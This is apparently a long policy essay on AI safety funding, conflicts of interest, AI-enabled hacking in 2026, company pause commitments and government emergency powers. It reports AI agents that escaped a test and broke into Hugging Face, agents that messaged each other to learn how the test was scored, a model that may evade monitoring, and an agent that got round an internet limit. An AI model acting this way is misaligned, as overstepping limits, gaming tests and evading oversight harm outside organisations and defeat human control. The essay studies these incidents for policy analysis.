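| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion in 2025 | Grants for all causes, of which AI safety is one of about a dozen |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026 | Grants for all causes, including medical research |
| Longview Philanthropy | $266 million from 2018 to June 2026 | AI grants it made or recommended, mostly with other people's money |
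| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | A ceiling that includes other causes, such as animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30–40 million a year recently | Mostly work on the most extreme AI risks |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million a year | Small grants, many of them to individuals |

Adding up the table would give a meaningless total, because the two largest entries are mostly for other causes and some of the same dollars can appear more than once. Suppose a donor promises $30 million over three years on the advice of one organisation, and sends it through a second organisation that makes smaller grants. In the first year, researchers receive $5 million. The donor and the adviser may each report $30 million and the grant-maker $5 million. Adding these reports would give $65 million, although only $5 million has paid for any work.

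Delays in publishing grants can make funding appear to fall when it is rising. By the summer of 2026, Coefficient's main AI fund listed 184 grants for 2025 and only 46 for 2026, although Coefficient planned to more than double its spending on AI safety in 2026.

It is also easy to overestimate a funder's annual giving. Longview's published total rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gives an estimate of $354 million for the year, but one or two very large grants may have fallen in the first half. The earlier total may also have been out of date, since Longview says it directed more than $60 million in 2025 alone, which would leave less than $29 million for the previous seven years.

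Private funding for AI safety in 2026 probably amounts to several hundred million dollars. A more precise estimate would require each funder to list the amount, recipient and year of each payment, and to exclude money it had received from other funders.

#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, has three programmes, covering life sciences, "AI resilience" and civil society. AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so research on controlling advanced AI receives only part of one programme's budget. Three of the projects the foundation announced in September 2026 concerned voice technology, health data and forecasts for small farmers.

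By mid-2026 the foundation had announced about $130 million in grants, compared with the $1 billion it planned to give that year. Some of that money may not have been paid yet, because foundations typically pay grants in instalments after signing an agreement, sometimes only once the recipient has met agreed conditions. A laboratory with a three-year, $9 million grant may have received only $3 million so far. Someone deciding whether the field needs more money can use the amount paid to judge what work can happen now and the amount approved to judge what recipients can plan for.

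### Cash and credits

AI companies often give access to their own products instead of money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Public funding for the laboratory is £100 million, so counting the credits as cash would make its budget look up to three times as large.

Credits usually cost the giver less than their face value. If a company spends 40p on computing for every £1 it charges, credits worth up to £200 million cost it at most £80 million, and less if some go unused. The laboratory cannot use them to pay salaries or buy a rival's product. If its scientists build their methods around two companies' models, they may also find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

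In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised security tools, training and technical support to water utilities, electricity grids, community banks and others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI made the promise on the day it introduced Astra, a model that the company said could at times try to evade human monitoring. The help may be valuable to a small utility with no security staff. But the $1 billion is OpenAI's own estimate of the services' value, and the company, not the foundation, is providing them.

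Computing power can be as useful as cash to a team that already has staff and needs to run large experiments, but donated computing is not always for safety work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife have bought capacity worth $108.3 million from CoreWeave, a cloud company in which Nvidia is a major investor, and given it to universities and charities for general science and AI research. Observer includes the gift in its survey of how AI's leading figures are shaping the technology's effects, but it should not count as spending on AI risk.

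### When the payer profits from AI

Tuna argues that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful and no comparable incentives to introduce it safely. If she is right, someone other than those companies has to pay for safety work. Yet much of the money for that work comes from people and organisations that would gain from faster AI progress.

The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. In October 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion. If it funded research that led regulators to delay OpenAI's products, and the company's value fell by 10%, the foundation would lose about $13 billion, thirteen times what it planned to give away in 2026. Its directors have legal duties to the foundation's mission and might still fund such research, but an outsider cannot tell whether they rejected a proposal because it was weak or because it could hurt OpenAI.

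Funders, researchers and inspectors often know each other well, which adds to the problem. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director shared a house with Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Another housemate, Paul Christiano, also worked at OpenAI. Christiano went on to lead safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such ties are partly a result of working in a small field where few people have the necessary expertise.

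Government institutes also have this conflict of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, which both help to pay for its grants. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its partners. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026.

Industry money can still do good, as it did when CFC producers paid for early research. But the directors of Turner Brothers tried to suppress the asbestos study that their own firm had commissioned. A recipient should insist on the right to publish without the donor's approval, and on several years' money in advance, so that the donor cannot cut off funding over an awkward result. The donor should also let someone else choose the projects. A compulsory levy on AI companies, collected and spent by a public body, would remove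 most of their influence over the research, though they could still lobby over the rate.

But until governments pay more, refusing all such money would leave some useful work undone, and research on a company's newest models usually needs the company's cooperation anyway.

### Did the money follow warnings or harm?

Putting the main payments beside the warnings and incidents gives a mixed answer:

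| Date | Warning or incident | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Researchers call publicly for work on AI safety | Musk gives $10 million, and Open Philanthropy starts funding the field |
| Spring 2023 | Open letters call for a pause and warn of human extinction | Britain announces £100 million |
| March 2024 | No major incident | The US institute receives its first $10 million |
| January 2026 | No major incident | Congress again provides up to $10 million |
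| April to June 2026 | 26 organisations ask Congress to increase funding | The administration's request for CAISI stands at $28 million |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Congress provides nothing more |
| September 2026 | OpenAI says Astra may try to evade monitoring | OpenAI promises $1 billion in tools and support |
| October 2026 | AI models find critical flaws in PHP, a common web programming language | Britain announces its Budget package |

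Funders in 2015 and 2023 were responding to warnings, since AI had not yet done the kind of harm the warnings described. The sums were modest, and in the United States they stopped growing. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million for 2024, and the amount was the same two years later, even though the systems to be tested were much more capable.

The increases of 2026 are harder to explain. Several were under way before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach does not explain all of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 universities, companies and other groups asked for more money in April. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the spending bill that covers NIST, dates from May. Gates and Szakal presented the request for $28 million in June, and Longview had reported its large increase by then. Obernolte did cite the breach as proof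 that CAISI's mission was urgent, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in it.

The breach has not led to any American funding so far. It was an attack on a technology company and, unlike Hurricane Katrina, killed nobody and left no voters homeless, so there was much less pressure to pass an emergency bill. The regular budget was also already late.

Britain's package seems to respond partly to harm and partly to warnings. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports it alongside the year's security incidents, and the PHP flaws had forced websites offline two days before the Treasury's first announcement. But officials are unlikely to have designed so large a package in two days, and techUK had already requested more money for the institute in September. The agent unit looks like a response to harm, because it deals with the kind of incident that had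 just happened and it was not on the Treasury's list of 24 October. The £165 million for biosecurity looks like a response to a warning, because none of the year's main incidents was biological.

Other motives may matter more than either. Gates and Szakal justify CAISI's funding increase mainly by citing "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and the work would include analysing Chinese models. NASA's asteroid budget grew when asteroid work fitted plans for human spaceflight. Private giving may have risen partly because the AI boom made some donors richer. Funders who want these budgets to last could therefore consider what would happen to them if relations with China improved or AI shares fell.

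### Why so little came earlier

The usual explanation is a shortage of qualified people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the specialists CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Foundations are short of qualified people too. In mid-2026 about 30 of Coefficient's grant staff seemed to focus on AI safety, and Longview had roughly 13 such staff. The Long-Term Future Fund had the equivalent of one full-time employee and was looking for new leaders, so it warned applicants of delays.

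But the shortage of people depends partly on money, as Kratsios himself said when explaining why CAISI needed a larger budget. Higher pay can attract specialists immediately, though some will only move from one safety team to another. Training new ones takes longer. Suppose it takes two years to train a competent tester, and a funder triples its budget in 2026 without having paid for any training. Until 2028, most of the increase will go on higher salaries for the same people. If the funder had spread the same total over 2024 to 2026, it would have had more testers when it needed them. The shortage is a good reason to spend carefully in any one year, but it makes the slow spending of 2024 look worse.

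Doubt about the risk may also explain why governments have spent little on testing. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. A legislator could reasonably conclude that nobody knows how large the risk is. That might justify postponing expensive restrictions, but it does not justify a small budget for testing, because governments need tests to find out whether the risk is real.

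Testing can be worth its cost even if a disaster is unlikely. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 1% chance each year that AI causes $1 trillion of damage, which is an average loss of $10 billion a year. Testing that costs $100 million pays for itself if it reduces that loss by only 1%. If the chance of the disaster is 0.1%, testing has to reduce the loss by 10%, which is harder but still plausible. Someone who opposes the spending has to believe that the risk is very small or that testing would hardly change what anybody does.

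That last belief points to the most convincing explanation, at least for the US budget, which is that advocates have not agreed on what the government should buy. The 26 organisations asked Congress to increase NIST's funding but named no sum. Obernolte proposed five times the amount in his own bill, then withdrew the proposal. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and its leading Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, both supported more money. Since both parties are willing but there is no agreed figure, what is missing is probably a costed plan, like the 2010 report that showed what larger budgets for asteroid searches would achieve.

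A foundation could pay within months for a plan that lists the tests CAISI should run, the staff and computing they require, and what officials would do differently if a model failed. The plan should show what CAISI could achieve with perhaps $20 million, $50 million and $100 million a year, so that Congress could see what each increase would add.

This explanation works less well for private funders, who do not need Congress to agree on a list and can try several approaches at once. Caution and a shortage of staff are more likely explanations for Coefficient.

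### AI in the 2026 elections

Politicians may now have more reason to act. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute what is probably the same poll to NBC and see the result as a mandate to address AI policy.

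The poll supports the case for funding AI safety less than it appears to. It combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity and water use. Voters would have given the same answer whether they were angry about a power bill, feared rogue agents or wanted a data centre for the jobs. People may also call an issue important when a pollster mentions it, even if it did not change their vote. It would have been better to ask whether they would support a candidate who moved money from another programme to testing AI systems.

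Politicians' actions afterwards are more informative. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when AI systems malfunction. Several senior Democrats promised investigations. But Lau and colleagues also cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' authority. Divided responsibility for a threat can hinder action in Congress, as it can among agencies.

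The industry is spending heavily on politics too. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, about ten times CAISI's 2026 budget. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. A member of Congress who votes for stronger oversight can now expect both opposition and support from AI companies, whereas usually a united industry faces a scattered public.

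The new majority could increase CAISI's budget early in 2027 if Congress postpones the spending bills again. This should be one of the easier decisions, because the Republican administration has already requested $28 million and members of both parties say CAISI needs more than it has. If CAISI still receives $10 million for 2027, voters' concern about AI will have had no effect on the only federal budget specifically for testing AI.

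## Acting on warnings of sudden gains in AI capability

With more money, CAISI could tell officials sooner what new AI systems can do, but officials would still have to respond before knowing how much harm to expect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society is slow to collect and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

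The dilemma is hardest during a capability jump, when AI systems improve more or faster than those who must respond had planned for. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the length of programming tasks that AI agents can reliably complete rose from under ten minutes of a person's work to about half an hour. They also warn that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice.

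### Three answers to the evidence dilemma

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments make proof harder to get by demanding it before they act. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. A good safety record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986.

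They distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from procedural requirements, such as registering large models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone rules of the first type, but it is a reason to adopt procedural requirements, which cost less and produce information. They list 15 such measures. In February 2025 Britain and the United States each had one fully in place, a government AI institute, while the European Union had nine.

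Other researchers want a high standard of evidence for policies that would be hard to reverse. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others took this view in a 2024 article, which Casper and his co-authors criticise. The best argument for it is that a bad rule can last for decades and discredit better ones. While they wait for such evidence, governments can pay for tests, make companies disclose the results, and protect outside researchers, who may break a company's terms of service by probing its safeguards. Governments can also agree in advance what evidence would justify which response, which people can do even if they disagree about whether a danger will appear in two years or twenty.

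Casper and his co-authors point out that five of the 17 had ties to AI or technology companies that the article did not disclose. That is a reason to check the argument against other sources, but the two groups' proposals overlap so much that they disagree mostly about the costlier rules.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather make society resilient than target risks that nobody can measure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of AI risk rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they can differ by orders of magnitude. A government that restricts people's freedom because of such estimates, they say, will struggle to justify it to anyone who does not share its beliefs. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies would also be hard to enforce, because the knowledge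 is widespread and costs are falling. If the limit did hold, many services would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses.

They would instead spend on measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and getting AI tools to the people who defend computer networks. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that resilience suits AI because its effects are hard to foresee. They also favour competition and openly available models, though they concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

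Building resilience also takes time. A hospital can install a security update in a day, but it may need years to replace equipment that no longer receives updates. If AI capability jumps before the equipment is replaced, the hospital will be unprotected even though its plan was sensible.

All three groups support incident reporting and better access for independent researchers, so a legislature can adopt those measures without settling the argument. On stronger measures, they part over a few factual questions:

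| Question | Answer that favours restricting AI early | Answer that favours waiting or building resilience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How soon does a new capability cause harm? | Within months, before defences are ready | Over years, as people slowly adopt it |
| Whom does AI help more? | Attackers | Defenders |
| Will companies reveal dangers voluntarily? | Rarely | Usually, or outsiders will find them |
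| Which is harder to undo? | The harm | The restriction |

### AI and hacking in 2025 and 2026

Computer security is the best field for studying how people act on warnings of sudden gains in AI capability, because AI's hacking ability improved sharply within about a year and many of the dates are public.

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to under five months. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had since exceeded both trends.

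The difference matters for planning. A US agency that starts preparing a budget request in early 2027 gets the money about 20 months later. In that time, the length of these tasks would grow nearly sixfold if it doubles every eight months, and 16-fold if it doubles every five. But test tasks are easier than breaking into a network whose owners are watching, so the trend does not measure how fast real attacks will increase.

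Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws first. In May it demonstrated the model to members of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to ExecutiveGov. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security on 2 June. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, then told federal agencies to fix their most dangerous flaws first.

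The clearest official warning came on 22 June, from the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a joint statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*.

#### The Hugging Face breach

Three weeks later, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's own agents got out of the test environment and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

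METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but they had been exchanging messages. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

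Experts had warned about criminals using AI and about AI systems acting outside human control. This breach involved the second danger, although the loss of control was not permanent. It also partly answers one of the questions in the table. OpenAI published a detailed report, but the victim found the attack first, and an outside company could not have known what was happening inside OpenAI's tests.

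#### The August letter

On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They considered hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure that carries internet traffic most at risk. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) notes that banks and insurers also signed the warning.

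Many of the letter's signatories sell security products, and the AI companies were building the systems they warned about. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, reports that the signatories wanted more money for defence. But the insurers' support counts for more because they would pay for some of the damage, just as insurers' refusal to cover asbestos workers counted for more. Government agencies had given much the same warning in June, so the letter added support but not much new information.

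#### The PHP flaws

In October AI's effect on security reached ordinary websites. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) gives the fullest dates:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, learns of a weakness but finds no way to exploit or fix it |
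| 30 July 2026 | At the foundation's request, the security company Calif begins examining PHP with OpenAI's tools |
| 11 August | A Calif researcher finds a way to exploit the weakness |
| 20 October | Details leak, two days before the planned announcement |
| 21 October | PHP's developers release the fixes a day early |

A researcher using AI took 12 days to exploit a weakness that human experts had judged too complex to exploit. People had reasonably set the old warning aside, but it became urgent because attackers' tools had improved. Other organisations probably have lists of flaws they once considered harmless, and could start by checking those.

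Defenders had ten weeks to prepare. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI told CISA and other government bodies about the flaws, and that the internet company Cloudflare began blocking attacks about nine hours before the announcement. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reporting by WIRED and the Guardian, says that Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and later millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

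It is unclear how much damage the attackers did. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October, while Amazon's security team said attackers were widely exploiting the flaw. Both may be true if Amazon was counting attempts. In November PHP's developers fixed another 18 flaws, some as dangerous as the first two, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

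Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated searches for flaws to help defenders more than attackers, and they can cite this case as evidence. Defenders found the PHP flaws first and kept them secret for almost long enough. But this depended on the foundation asking for help in July. A criminal with an equally good model could have found the same weakness in August and had ten weeks to use it. Website owners who run old versions of PHP will not get an official fix.

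The June statement came four months before the PHP emergency, so its timeline was right. In four months an organisation can list its systems and practise updating them quickly, but it can't get a new security programme through a public budget.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. Specialists put the chance at 8.6%, and forecasters with strong records put it at 2.3%. Leading systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

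In a 2025 study of biological risk, the institute found that experts had made the same error. Most of them thought that AI would not match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. When researchers ran the comparison, a model available that spring already matched the team. The experts had estimated that this ability would raise the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA could lower it to 0.4%. By their own reasoning, the safeguards were needed about five years earlier than they had expected.

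In a spring 2026 survey, the institute's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it comes this century. The term here means AI that outperforms top professionals in almost all non-physical occupations. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These errors do not show that forecasters underestimate the harm. An AI system can do well on a mathematics test long before it changes much outside the test, and experts' estimates of the chance of extinction remain impossible to check. The record gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of forecasts, but the errors about capability run in the same direction, as do the UK institute's two estimates, so a planner can correct for them. If experts expect a capability in 2030, a prudent planner would have the response ready by 2028. A response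 that depends on what a system can already do, whatever the date, would be safer still.

### If-then commitments

Companies' if-then commitments work in that way, because each promised measure depends on what a model can do. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents containing such promises, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's document, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". Its commitment on hacking has four parts:

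| Part | OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Test | OpenAI's own evaluations, with some work by outside testers |
| Required safeguard | Strong protections while OpenAI is still developing the model, as well as before release |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a committee of the board |

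Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in tests, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. To allow for this, OpenAI can apply the safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. It did so in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking as a precaution. However, OpenAI still makes this decision itself, and it loses money if it delays a product.

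#### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, promising to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

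A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals do not, the most advanced models will soon come from companies that take less care, and the pause will have protected nobody. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety when they are closely matched, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Promises like these can restrain a whole industry only if an outside body enforces them on every company.

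#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 offers a better test, because it reached its highest threshold and also had serious incidents:

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that its new model, Astra, was Critical for hacking | Paused internal work on Astra that lacked stronger controls |
| 18 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July | Announced a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
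| 1–3 September | It classed Astra as Critical | Limited the full hacking abilities to a small group and began releasing a restricted version |
| By 25 September | An agent in training had got round a limit on its internet access | Paused other work in which its most capable models use tools |
| 28 September | A newer model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests | Reportedly shelved its release, planned for October |

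These dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and from reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India. The Vanguard USA adds that by late October OpenAI was moving the training of its most advanced models offline.

The threshold stopped some work on Astra and kept its most dangerous abilities from most customers. However, OpenAI did not say that Astra might be Critical until more than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and the broadest pauses followed incidents. Similarly, Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks in August, after its own breaches, although its policy no longer contained the old pledge.

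So incidents did more than triggers to make companies stop, though nobody outside OpenAI can know what it would have done about Astra without the July breach. One reason is that the thresholds measure what a model can do when asked, while the incidents arose because agents did things nobody had asked for. A company could fix this by adding a threshold for behaviour, such as any unauthorised contact with an outside system during a test, and promising to stop that type of test until someone independent has found the cause. OpenAI's decision in late September suggests that it now gives such behaviour more weight.

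### What governments can do at short notice

Companies can pause their own work within hours. Governments had much less power to make them do so in December 2026, especially in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based:

| Measure | What it provides | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order of 2 June | Government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | In force, but voluntary |
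| White House accord of 29 September | Internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews at six companies | Voluntary, with the first deadline on 31 December |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or shut down a dangerous system | In committee |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board to investigate major hacking and AI incidents | Introduced in the House |
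| EU AI Act | Power to test, restrict or withdraw a model | In force |

#### Early access and compulsory reviews

The June order told officials to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to show their models to the government before release (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry wanted 14. The final order set the period at 30 days. It also expressly rules out a compulsory licence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

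CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported in August that the administration's framework for testing AI models was complete. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, regards the framework as effectively a licensing system, and says that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether companies may also share them with foreign governments. Keeping the details of a hacking test secret may be sensible, but it is harder to defend hiding the list of who has to take the test, because nobody can then check whether a company has skipped it.

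The September accord relies on companies to police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page set of commitments and the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials formed in October and due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board review by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to check whether companies comply, but a company that misses them faces no penalty.

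The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before releasing or substantially changing it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

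The obvious objection to such a law is that it would delay improved models, including for the people who defend hospitals and banks. A two-month delay is probably tolerable for the few models it would cover. A more practical weakness, MeriTalk reports, is that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would end up approving models by default. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, so the NSA would need enough staff before the law took effect.

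#### Shutdown orders

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

The bill might not have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, but the attack was over within three days. Congress could fix both problems by extending the bill to any test that reaches an outside system and requiring a first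 report within 24 hours.

A shutdown can do harm, because businesses and public services increasingly depend on these systems. An official whose only option was a total shutdown might well hesitate to act, so the power to order a slowdown may prove more useful. Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus from January, which improves the bill's chances in 2027.

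Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reporting from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Trahan proposed a version of this in November. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. A weak federal law that replaced such rules would leave officials with less information than they have now.

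#### An incident board

The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board inside CISA to investigate major incidents and recommend changes, much as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does after crashes. ExecutiveGov reports that the board's findings could not make anyone liable. This should encourage companies to be candid, which partly addresses the complaint by Casper and his co-authors that firms avoid writing down dangers. But the board would have no enforcement powers and would need a majority vote to open each investigation. Congress could strengthen it cheaply by requiring companies and agencies to reply publicly to its recommendations within 90 days, as the transportation secretary must for NTSB recommendations.

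#### Europe's powers

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict or withdraw one that poses a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are better suited to product disputes than to emergencies. They mainly concern models on the European market, so it is less clear how they apply to an internal test in California. The Commission also has to gather evidence and respect the company's right to be heard. A withdrawal order would do little about a model whose files are already on thousands of private computers.

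#### What emergency planners find missing

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found gaps in the US government's ability to detect and respond to three events: an AI system escaping control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) calls for agreed definitions and warning signs, clear rules on who alerts whom, and plans for containing a system that is out of control.

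The events of 2026 support their concern. In July, nobody at OpenAI connected the attack to the company's own agents until a week after it had ended. The response went better in October, largely because the defenders already knew one another and had spent ten weeks preparing. Most proposals in Congress apply before a model's release or after an investigation, and only the Kill Switch Act deals with the hours in between.

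Governments can rehearse those hours without a new law. The Super Intelligence Force could invite the six companies that signed the accord to replay the July breach, starting when a victim notices an intruder and does not know where it came from. Officials should record how long it takes to identify the responsible company, reach someone there who can stop the agents, and confirm that the agents have stopped. If the officials find that they lack the authority to give a necessary order, they can tell Congress exactly which power they need.
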